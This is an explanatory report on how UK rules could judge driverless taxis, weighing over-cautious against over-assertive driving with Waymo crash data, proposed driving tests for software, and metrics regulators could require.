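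The Act would allow a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the UK government proposes one equivalent to it. Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low for machines that never get tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The government agreed with the companies, and expects that a higher standard would delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they bring. It stresses that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

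The government also decided to base the principles on how a car behaves, under five themes:

- control of the vehicle
- anticipating, noticing and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
- interaction with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

It added principles that apply only to self-driving cars. One is that designers should consider the particular features of the territory where the cars will drive. For Waymo, these would include everything in the table above.

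### Who can let the taxis start

Until the full system is in force, a company that wants to run driverless taxis can apply for an automated passenger services permit. The government grants the permit, but a London service also needs Transport for London's consent. Wright reports that none of the three groups planning a London service had formally applied by 15 October 2026. The groups are Waymo, Wayve with Uber, and the taxi app Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu.

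TfL is writing guidance on what it will consider, which may cover the number of cars and where they can go. But it can give or refuse consent only once for each permit. Christine Calderato, its strategy director, told the committee that TfL would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". This leaves TfL poorly placed to deal with over-cautious driving, because it must decide before it has seen a large driverless fleet on London's streets, and problems that are minor with 12 cars may become serious with 1,000. The committee wants the government to transfer the licensing power to TfL, which already licenses London's ordinary taxis and minicabs.

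### Is an obstructive car careful and competent?

Suppose a driverless taxi stops for three minutes behind a car that has already finished parking. The taxi hits nobody and obeys every sign, but it holds up a bus carrying 60 people, who lose three hours in total.

The taxi may have broken the law anyway. Driving without reasonable consideration for other road users is an offence, so needless obstruction could count as a traffic infraction. But proving that the wait was unreasonable would be much harder than reading a speed from the car's records.

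The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, had consulted on two alternatives to the careful and competent driver standard. One was a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the other was being safer overall than the average human driver. A taxi that never moved would meet both, but under the careful and competent standard, needless waiting can count as bad driving even when nobody gets hurt, as it does in a driving test.

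Whether it will do so depends on how the government applies it. One of the five themes is interaction with other road users, which an obstructive car does badly. DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency have also adapted the driving examiners' framework for self-driving cars, initially to assess vehicles for commercial pilots. If they keep the heading for undue hesitation, a car that repeatedly failed to take usable gaps would have trouble passing.

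In discussing the standard, the UK government mentions caution mainly as a possible side effect. One respondent warned that if a higher standard made self-driving cars too cautious, human drivers might become more aggressive around them. The government has reason to take this seriously because the Act's second aim is to make roads safer overall. If drivers swerve into the oncoming lane to get past stopped self-driving taxis, the taxis are making the road more dangerous even if they never hit anything. Delays that endanger nobody are mainly TfL's concern, and TfL has little power over them once a service has started.

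The Act deals with stranded cars more directly. If the government sets up a licensing scheme for companies that run cars with no driver, it must aim to make those companies generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. A company whose taxis regularly blocked streets while waiting for remote help could then have trouble keeping its licence.

### Is a smooth but speeding car careful and competent?

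A self-driving taxi that does 34 mph in a 30 mph zone because the traffic around it does is committing a traffic infraction, even if it never brakes hard and its passengers find the ride pleasant. Many people in Britain drive like this, but the standard isn't the average driver, and obeying traffic rules is another of the five themes.

An "acceptably low risk" of infractions isn't zero, so the Act leaves room for unintended errors. A car that missed a new 20 mph sign once in 100,000 miles might still pass the test, but one designed to match the traffic would break the limit whenever the traffic did, which is hard to call a low risk. A company couldn't defend this by showing that its driving policy had copied careful human drivers, because a driver who habitually does 34 mph in a 30 mph zone isn't careful in the relevant sense.

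A speeding car could also bring consequences sooner. Under the Act, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation without the company's agreement after a single traffic infraction. It doesn't have to, and grounding a whole fleet over one missed sign would be absurd. But a company will know that one speeding taxi can put its authorisation at risk, whereas the case against a taxi that waits too long will usually be debatable.

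This gives companies a reason to make their cars too cautious, which could leave London with many taxis that obey the law but hold up traffic. The government could reduce the imbalance by stating in the final principles that a careful and competent driver goes when it is safe and reasonable to do so. It wouldn't need to relax the speed limit for self-driving cars, because a taxi can take a safe gap promptly without exceeding 30 mph.

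## Does driving more like a human make a self-driving car safer?

Supporters of humanlike driving argue that it makes self-driving cars more predictable. If most drivers would take a gap and a self-driving car brakes instead, the driver behind may run into it. Others argue that human drivers cause a lot of crashes, so a car that copies them also copies some of the habits that cause crashes. Eric Teoh led a study of Waymo's crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), he points out that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as he knows, don't speed.

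Both arguments can be right, because a car can copy the way people signal without copying the way they speed.

### How speed affects crashes

The World Health Organization estimates that a 1% rise in average speed increases the risk of a fatal crash by 4% and of a serious crash by 3%. If the average speed on a road rose from 30 to 31.5 mph, fatal crashes would therefore rise by about a fifth. The estimate describes all the traffic on a road, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen if one company's cars sped up.

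A faster car also hits harder if it can't stop in time. Suppose that two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, one from 30 mph and the other from 36 mph. Where the slower car stops, the faster one is still doing:

√(36² − 30²) = about 20 mph

*Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013) estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of dying is 10% at an impact speed of 24 mph, 25% at about 32 mph and 50% at about 41 mph. The data came from American crashes in the 1990s. Older people face a higher risk. Most people would survive being hit at 20 mph, but the slower car would not have hit them.

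Small differences in speed matter even when a car is moving slowly. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the collision. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped in time, because 15² is less than 17² − 6². Waymo says its car braked better than a human could have, which may be true, but a careful driver might already have slowed down.

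### Are slow drivers as dangerous as fast ones?

The idea that slow drivers crash as often as fast ones goes back to a 1964 study by David Solomon, a US government researcher. Solomon compared the speeds of about 10,000 vehicles in crashes on rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic on the same roads. Drivers near the average speed crashed least, and the crash rate rose as drivers went slower or faster than that, giving a U-shaped curve. If this were right, a self-driving car that kept to the limit while everyone else broke it would be more likely to crash than one that kept up with traffic.

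Later researchers criticised how Solomon had measured speed. The speeds of the crashed vehicles came from crash reports, which relied on estimates by drivers, police and witnesses. Many of the vehicles counted as slow were also only slowing down to turn or had just pulled out. When researchers excluded turning vehicles in a study around 1970, the extra risk at low speeds became much smaller.

Errors in the speed estimates can produce a U-shaped curve even if speed has no effect on risk. Suppose 1% of drivers go 30 mph on a road where most people do 50 mph, and these slow drivers have 1% of the crashes, or 10 out of 1,000. If the police wrongly record another 20 crashed cars as doing 30 mph, the slow drivers seem to have 30 crashes, three times their share. The same thing happens at very high speeds, because few people drive that fast either.

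*Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) avoided much of this problem by reconstructing crashes in 60 km/h (37 mph) zones in Adelaide, Australia. It compared 151 cars that had been travelling freely before a crash with other cars at the same places and times of day. The risk of an injury crash doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit. Slower drivers had no clear increase in risk, but the study included too few of them to rule out a small increase.

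A car doing 24 mph on a busy 35 mph road can still cause trouble by tempting other drivers to overtake. But this research gives no good reason for a self-driving car to exceed the limit to match the traffic, because the extra risk from speeding is well established, unlike any extra risk from driving at the limit.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of any driverless taxi company. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 183 instead of 1,024. The count includes any crash that injured someone, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault.

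To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo starts with police crash records and total mileage for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common on dense city streets. Finally, it increases the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police.

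This last step counts every 68 reported human crashes as 100, which raises the human rate from about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so the correction changes the reduction from about 74% to 82%. Some correction is fair, because Waymo has to report every injury crash and human drivers often don't. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, without any correction for unreported crashes.

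Waymo's researchers have published this method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently with results for 56.7 million miles. The newer figures use the same method but haven't been peer-reviewed.

IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. This excluded the many minor crashes that companies must report but human drivers usually don't. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same areas.

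The choice of comparison area matters a lot in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes, but IIHS's is only 1.27. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's weighting makes sense, but it also accounts for much of why the company looks so good there. Even against IIHS's lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes, though this figure is based on only about five crashes.

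Empty cars also make the record look better, because nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymos in IIHS's 64 crashes had no one on board. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers all American driverless car companies, Jang (2026) found that somebody got hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless car crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's airbag result, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

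Teoh and colleagues also warn that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo's record is a comparison with the average driver, so it doesn't show that its cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver. When Waymo reconstructs individual conflicts, it compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they travel.

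The results also apply only in limited settings. Analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). techUK told the London Assembly that "international deployment data" showed 82% fewer injury crashes. That figure matches Waymo's American one, so it is hardly evidence about Wayve, whose cars use a different system.

The engineering professor Philip Koopman (2023) estimated in a presentation, *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles of driving. Waymo has now driven well over twice that, and the evidence on injury crashes is strong. But the company still considers its mileage too low for a separate statistical test of fatal crashes.

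### Who runs into whom?

If unusual driving surprises people, the effect should show up in the types of crashes that occur. The table gives Waymo's estimates for injury crashes through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
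| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary, after another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver hit the Waymo. IIHS found that Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, with two such crashes. Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, or 20% of the 64 crashes. This was 40% below the human rate, but the margin of error runs from 65% below to 3% above.

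Waymo's own figures are less favourable. Each two-vehicle rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that is hit, so an average human driver is in each position equally often. That means the car would be the one hit in about 85 of the 169 expected crashes. If Waymos were the ones hit in nearly all of their 88 crashes, they were hit from behind about as often as human-driven cars, or about 50% more often without the correction for unreported crashes. So Waymo has almost stopped hitting other cars from behind, but it's unclear whether its cars are hit from behind any less often than those driven by people.

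These crashes don't necessarily mean that the Waymo did something odd. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, or 62%, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The share is higher than IIHS's 20% partly because the two studies counted different crashes, and IIHS included many without injuries. The Waymo was:

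- stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 cases
- moving in 13
- giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle in 6
- stopped for a passenger in 4
- in a line of stopped cars in 1

A human driver would also have stopped at the red lights, so more human-like driving wouldn't have prevented those crashes. It might have prevented some of the others, because in a couple of cases the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there, such as a "potential nearby emergency vehicle". Understanding AI concludes that when Waymos made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place.

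Jang compared how often driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. In the more serious crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang notes that this ratio makes driverless cars look better than they are if their abrupt braking causes people to hit them more often. However, driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, so the data don't suggest that they get hit because they stop more.

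Driverless cars seem to be good at turning across oncoming traffic. Jang found that the share of crashes involving such turns was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and Jang couldn't fully check this category, but Waymo's 96% reduction at junctions supports the finding. Waiting for larger gaps may help, as may better detection.

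Bolder driving could do the most damage at junctions. If it halved Waymo's rear-end injury crashes, it would prevent 44 of the 88. But if it also reduced Waymo's advantage at junctions from 96% to 85%, it would add about 46 crashes there, cancelling the benefit. Waymo would do better to copy how smoothly people brake and where they stop, and to keep its current gaps unless it can show that smaller ones are just as safe.

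### Did Waymo's bolder driving change its record?

Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025, but its published figures pool all its software versions. Subtracting Waymo's December 2025 totals from its June 2026 totals still allows a rough comparison. The table leaves out Atlanta because Waymo added it to the totals between those dates.

| | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
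| Miles driven | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | about 122 | about 54 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 3.90 | about 3.3 |
| Difference from humans | −82% | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate fell by 17%, but the human benchmark fell by about as much, probably because Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in places with fewer crashes. Waymo's record compared with human drivers didn't change, so the lower crash rate doesn't show that assertive driving is safer.

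This is some evidence that the new style hasn't caused a large rise in crashes, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. With only 54 crashes, chance alone could move the result by about a quarter in either direction. The first period also includes much of 2025, when some cars may already have been driving more assertively, and Waymo may have revised older figures between the two releases. The IIHS study ends in 2024, too early to measure the effect of the change. Counts of minor crashes from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable, because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting them that month.

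To isolate the effect of assertiveness, researchers would need the mileage and crashes for each software version in each city. They would also need to know how the driving changed between versions, for example in the average gap the cars accept. The best evidence would come from a trial in which Waymo randomly assigned cars the older or newer driving style and ran them on the same streets in the same weeks.

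Even that trial would take a long time if it counted only injury crashes. If the baseline rate were 0.6 crashes per million miles, each group would need about 130 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month between its March and June 2026 totals, so the trial would take over a year. Detecting a 20% increase would take about seven years, unless the fleet grew. Researchers would get an answer sooner by counting something more common, such as how often the driver behind has to brake hard.

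### Harm that crash counts miss

In October 2025, a routing mistake sent a Waymo that wasn't ready for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely in the next two minutes. The driver of a fifth tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

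Waymo reported this crash to NHTSA, but its rules for comparing its cars with human drivers exclude it. The comparison covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touches the Waymo. Requiring contact is reasonable, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. But it means the comparison misses one of the main ways an over-cautious car can hurt people, which is by contributing to a crash without being touched.

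Human drivers also seem to sideswipe stopped driverless cars unusually often. Jang found that the driverless car was stationary in 65% of same-direction sideswipes, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Some of these cars may have stopped in awkward places, so other drivers had to squeeze past. Others may have detected the danger and stopped just before impact, in which case caution made the crash less severe.

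A few people behave much worse. In one crash that Understanding AI reviewed, an SUV cut off a Waymo, reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. Most of the evidence on milder behaviour, such as following too closely or pushing in, comes from simulators. Using a simulator, Broaddus and colleagues found that drivers went first more often when a self-driving car always yielded. Crash reports can't be used to measure how common milder behaviour is on real roads, because they leave out encounters that end safely.

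Peter Norton, a transport researcher quoted in KCRW's *Waymo*, warns that a company can get a good safety record by making its cars too cautious to get anywhere in a reasonable time. Waymo's cars do get people to their destinations, but how much they slow everyone else down is mostly unmeasured. San Francisco records incidents of stalled cars and blocked fire crews, but not how much time people lost, and companies don't have to publish how much their cars delay buses.

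Some delay would be worth accepting. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent one injury crash for every 323,000 miles they drive. If they delayed other road users by a total of one minute for every 100 miles, that would add up to about 54 hours for each injury crash prevented. Most people would probably accept that, especially when it is spread over thousands of drivers. But if the delay were ten minutes for every 100 miles, the total would be about 540 hours, and it would be worth making the cars less hesitant even if that made them slightly less safe.

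Empty cars also add to traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, carrying a passenger one mile would take two miles of driving. There would be about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, still well below the human benchmark of 3.77, but the same trips would create twice as much traffic as they would with no empty miles. Human taxis also drive without passengers, so a fair comparison would count their empty miles too.

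Averages like these are no use for judging delays to emergency vehicles. An hour's delay to one ambulance could kill somebody, while the same total delay spread across 60 bus passengers is a nuisance. Even a few minutes can matter in a cardiac arrest. To compare the delays caused by driverless cars and human drivers, researchers would need fire and ambulance services to record how long each driverless car delayed them and what they were responding to.

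## How can driving behaviour be checked before and after a car drives alone?

Waymo's crash record covers more than 270 million driverless miles. A company that is about to launch has no such record, and it can't responsibly put an unproven car on the road just to get one. An established company has a similar problem every time it updates its software, because the new version may not drive like the one that produced the record. Regulators therefore need ways to check how a car drives before anyone gets hurt.

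### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a certain kind of crash happens at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is about:

e^(−rn)

After n miles with no crash, a very high crash rate r is implausible. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce no crashes in n miles only 5% of the time. Setting the formula for that probability equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

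A company would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars have fewer than one per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States. A single fatal crash, even one the car did nothing to cause, would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives 17 million miles a month and would take about a year and a half to reach 300 million, while Wayve's 12 London taxis would take nearly 700 years at 100 miles a day each.

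The software would also have to stay the same throughout. If Waymo released a new version every month, each would drive about 17 million miles, and a clean record would show only that the rate was below 18 per 100 million miles. Pooling miles across versions is reasonable if they drive almost identically, but one update can change how a car responds to every gap in traffic.

Official mileage requirements are much lower. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, a company must test an ordinary-sized car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before the car can drive without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At Waymo's benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average human driver has an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A driver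 who crashed ten times as often would still have a 15% chance.

But 50,000 miles is plenty for finding common faults. If a car made no needless stops in that distance, the rule of three would put the rate below one per 17,000 miles.

### A driving test for software

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that an independent body could give to any self-driving car. The testers don't need access to the software, because they judge only how the car drives.

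One half, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as stopping for a pedestrian, turning left across traffic and responding to a car that cuts in. For the cut-in test, the researchers took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset. They worked out how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a crash at each combination of distance and speed, and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They left out cases that were trivial or beyond human ability, and chose more of the harder cases from the rest. The car drives each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

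In the other half, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a simulated town with roundabouts, traffic lights and other vehicles. The simulated drivers occasionally fail to notice a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted these lapses until the simulated drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan, or 3 times per million miles.

Crashes that rare would make the test very slow, so the program makes other vehicles do dangerous things more often and then corrects the result. Each crash counts not as 1 but as:

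W = chance of these events in normal traffic / chance of these events in the test

Suppose one driver in 10,000 would normally cut in dangerously at a certain spot, and the program raises this to one in 10. W is then 0.001. In 1,000 tries the car meets about 100 dangerous cut-ins. If it crashes in half of them, the 50 crashes count as 50 × 0.001, or 0.05 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is therefore 0.05 in 1,000 tries, or one in 20,000. Without this method, the program would need about 20,000 tries to see one crash.

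The results appeared in October 2026 in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The researchers mainly tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software that many academics use. It passed 6 of the 14 skill tests. In the simulated town, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. It received the exact positions of other road users, so its crashes came from bad predictions and decisions, not from faulty cameras.

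The researchers also graded the car's safety margins on a five-point scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The table shows both ends of the scale for five skills, judged as the car approached the other road user.

| Skill | Result | Collisions | Aggressive | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a car that cuts in | Pass | 0% | 3% | 79% |
| Responding to a car drifting over from the next lane | Pass | 0% | 51% | 32% |
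| Turning left across traffic | Fail | 3% | 10% | 66% |
| Responding to a car joining a roundabout | Fail | 46% | 53% | under 1% |
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crossing | Fail | 79% | 21% | 0% |

The same software was both too cautious and too aggressive. When turning left across traffic, it left an extremely wide margin in two-thirds of its runs and crashed in 3%. Making it more cautious or more aggressive everywhere would have fixed one problem and worsened the other.

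Some of Autoware's worst faults appeared only in the simulated town. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive straight through. At roundabouts, Autoware had the opposite fault. When it had right of way, it did not yield to an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path.

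The researchers also tested a Tesla running a 2024 version of FSD on a track. It passed all ten cases, which involved a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child stepping into the road. The result is encouraging, but a car that fails one case in ten on average would still pass ten in a row about 35% of the time.

The Autoware study shows that an outsider can find serious faults of both kinds without the developer's help. It doesn't show how well driverless taxis drive, because Liu and colleagues say Autoware may not perform as well as a commercial system like Waymo's. The test's only check on traffic law was whether the car obeyed a traffic light, and it didn't measure congestion. A car also passes a skill if it never crashes, however timidly it drives. British examiners can fail a learner for hesitating, and hesitation should also be grounds for failing a software test.

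### A model of a good driver

A test also needs a standard for what a good driver would have done. Waymo's older standard is NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), a computer model that estimates when a sober, attentive driver would react to a danger. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses it to judge Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes.

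In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a more complete virtual driver called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. It models what a person does as well as when, including whether they brake, swerve or do both. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how it works:

1. The model estimates where another vehicle is and how fast it is moving from how large it looks and how quickly it is growing. Like a person, it can't detect small differences in speed at a distance.
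2. It imagines many paths that the vehicle might take next.
3. It compares these futures with what it wants, such as keeping its speed, staying in its lane and not crashing. The worse its current plan looks, the more "surprise" it builds up.
4. When the surprise passes a threshold, it drops the plan and looks for a better one. It considers only a limited number, because people can't weigh up every option in half a second.

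The second step depends on driving norms. If the model treated every physically possible path as equally likely, it would predict that cars in the next lane could swerve into its path at any moment, and would take evasive action needlessly. It therefore assumes that other drivers will keep to their lanes and give way when they should. If a vehicle starts to break a norm, the model stops assuming that the vehicle will obey it. The same assumptions would explain why human drivers can pass within a couple of metres of oncoming traffic without slowing down.

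Engineers can compare a self-driving car with ReD by putting both in the same simulated emergency. Suppose a van pulls out and ReD's virtual driver hits it in 20 of 100 runs. The car did better than ReD if it hit the van in 5 runs, and worse if it hit the van in 40. Thousands of such comparisons could give "careful and competent", the phrase in Britain's proposed standard, a meaning that engineers can test without waiting for real crashes.

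Schumann and colleagues adjusted ReD by hand to match how people had behaved in studies of two emergencies, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car failed to give way at a junction. This is a good check that ReD resembles people, but it doesn't show that ReD is careful and competent, because that standard is partly a judgement about what the public should expect.

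The result of such a comparison also depends on when it starts. For the Santa Monica crash, starting when the child appears would ignore whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. Waymo says ReD can also model drivers who slow down before a conflict begins, which would make the comparison fairer.

ReD can't yet measure hesitation, because a car that never pulls out has no emergencies to handle badly. In principle, engineers could put the model at a junction where a car waited, and count the wait as needless if the model would nearly always have gone. However, the published version assumes that other vehicles don't react to its actions, so it couldn't learn that a van will slow down to let it in. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can try to extend it.

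### Who marks the work?

Waymo uses another AI system, the Waymo Critic, to look for bad driving in the miles its cars drive on roads each week and in simulation. The Critic checks traffic law, safety, how smoothly a car gets through a turn and how comfortably it brakes, so it should be able to catch some hesitation. Waymo says that without a good Critic, its driving system risks judging its own performance.

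Using a separate system helps, but Waymo still sets the standards for acceptable driving. If the company decides that a ten-second wait behind a parked van is acceptable, the Critic won't flag it. The two systems may also make the same mistakes. If both were trained on data in which stopped vehicles with flashing lights were usually delivery trucks, the Critic could fail to flag a car that drove past a stopped school bus. And if flagged events fall by half after an update, the cars may have improved, or the Critic may be flagging less of the same behaviour.

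An outside body could check how often the Critic misses bad driving without seeing Waymo's code. It could give independent reviewers a random sample of drives and ask them to mark every needless stop and unsafe gap. If they found 100 needless stops and the Critic had flagged 90 of them, the Critic would be missing about 10%. Reviewers would need to repeat this after major changes to the Critic, using drives that Waymo hadn't selected.

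### Measuring both kinds of error

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which include the times a safety driver took over. A company could report fewer disengagements by testing on easier roads or by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. The state has replaced these reports with more specific ones, some of which could be the basis for a balanced set of measures.

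| Measure | Fault it can reveal | What to count | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | Over-caution | Stops and hard braking with no good reason, per 1,000 miles | California's braking reports |
| Time blocking traffic | Over-caution | Minutes stopped in a live lane, and how many vehicles wait behind | California's immobilisation reports |
| Gaps accepted and refused | Both | Seconds until the next vehicle would arrive | Timing measures in Liu and colleagues |
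| Speed over the limit | Over-assertiveness | Time above the limit and the size of the excess | nuTonomy's scoring of speeding |
| Hard braking forced on others | Both | Times another driver has to brake sharply because of the car | California's threshold, applied to the other vehicle |

California's rules for reporting hard braking leave out a lot. A company must report braking if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. It must also report the kind of object the car's software identified as the reason for braking, which should help to reveal false alarms. But the rules cover only cars with a testing permit, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, so Waymo doesn't have to report a taxi that brakes for nothing on a 25 mph street in San Francisco.

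An immobilisation is a stop in a live lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. Companies must report how long each one lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. A stop may not count if the car sits still for four minutes and then moves off by itself. During the December 2025 power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. Emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The California State Assembly gives the power cut as an example of immobilisation but also says that the cars eventually finished their trips, so it is unclear how many of these stops Waymo would have to report under the new definition.

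A balanced set matters because the cheapest way to reduce one fault is often to increase the other. Suppose a developer can choose the shortest gap that a car will accept when turning across traffic, with these results for every 10,000 turns:

| Shortest gap accepted | Times another driver brakes hard | Usable gaps refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 40 | 500 |
| 7 seconds | 5 | 4,000 |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 20,000 |

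If a regulator tracks only hard braking, the developer's best choice is a minimum gap of 10 seconds, and the car will refuse an average of two usable gaps per turn. If managers track only journey times, 5 seconds looks best. A regulator could instead set a maximum for hard braking, such as 10 instances in 10,000 turns, and compare companies on how few usable gaps their cars refuse. The developer would then choose 7 seconds. To do better, it would have to improve the car's sensors or predictions, because changing the minimum gap would improve one number only by worsening the other.

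An average can hide driving that is sometimes too bold and sometimes too cautious. A car that takes 3-second gaps in traffic half the time and waits for 11-second gaps the other half averages 7 seconds, so companies should report the whole range of gaps.

### Expanding and updating

A company can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by starting small. California reviews expansions as well as launches. In January 2026, Waymo asked to carry passengers in more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle called the Ojai. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved the request in August, after receiving 29 supportive responses and protests from San Diego's transit system and its taxi advisory committee (CPUC, 2026). Waymo has also been selective about road types. Before the November ban, its cars used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026,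 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Adding cars within an approved area can also cause trouble. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. A power cut could then leave five times as many cars requesting help.

A change in driving style deserves to be checked as carefully as a launch in a new city. When Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025, it changed how they drove on every street they already served. Before such an update, a company could run the old and new versions through the same simulated junctions and tell the regulator what changed, for example that the typical gap in traffic the car accepts had fallen from 7 seconds to 6.

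The company could then give the update to 5% of its cars. For Waymo, those cars would drive about 850,000 miles a month. If they made another driver brake hard once every 1,000 miles, that would happen about 850 times a month, which is enough to detect a 20% increase.

The school-bus violations show why it isn't enough for a company to say it has fixed a fault. By 1 December 2025, two weeks after its software update, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, a school district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). The district had asked Waymo to stay away while children were getting on and off buses, and said the company refused. Waymo's cars stayed on the road when it announced a recall that month, because the recall was a software update.

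The closed-lane incidents also continued after a June recall, which Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. A recall obliges a company to provide a remedy, but someone still has to check that the remedy works. Before an update goes out, engineers should replay every known failure with the details changed, for example with a bus on a hill or cones knocked over by the wind.

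### What happens when a driverless car breaks the law?

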